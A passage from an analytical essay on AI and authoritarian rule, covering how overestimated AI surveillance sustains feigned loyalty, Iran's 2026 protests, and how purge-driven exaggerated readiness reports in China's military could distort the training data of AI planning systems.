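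Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Kuran's theory. People who believe the government sees everything pretend to be loyal, and the resulting data reassures the government. If they then discover how often the system fails, many may become bolder at the same time. Nobody has measured how much people overestimate surveillance, so it is hard to say how large this effect would be.

Iran shows that overcoming surveillance may do little to help protesters. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces despite AI-driven street surveillance. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still needed enough people who were willing to shoot, whereas a government with obedient autonomous weapons would not.

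### False reports as training data

Fear can also corrupt the information that a ruler's AI uses to run the army. By January 2026, Xi had lost five of the six members he appointed in 2022 to the commission that controls China's armed forces, most recently when its two most experienced commanders came under investigation. Lim argues that Xi seems to hope AI can compensate for commanders he doesn't trust. But officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness in their reports. AI systems that learn from those reports will repeat the exaggeration and may make it look more authoritative.

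The Chinese leadership knows about the false reports. Rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The military newspaper also discusses the quality of AI training data at length. Yet Lim searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command and party control and found none that connected officers' fear of the purges to bad data for military AI. Officers may have seen the connection and been unable to publish it. The search also can't show that any Chinese system has learned from false reports, so this part of the argument remains a plausible prediction.

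Falsified reports would mostly affect systems that help commanders plan, because these rely on what people report about troops and supplies. Systems for targeting or for tracking submarines learn mainly from sensors rather than from subordinates who may want to please their superiors. Falsified reports could therefore leave a ruler badly misinformed about the army while doing little harm to the weapons that might replace its soldiers.
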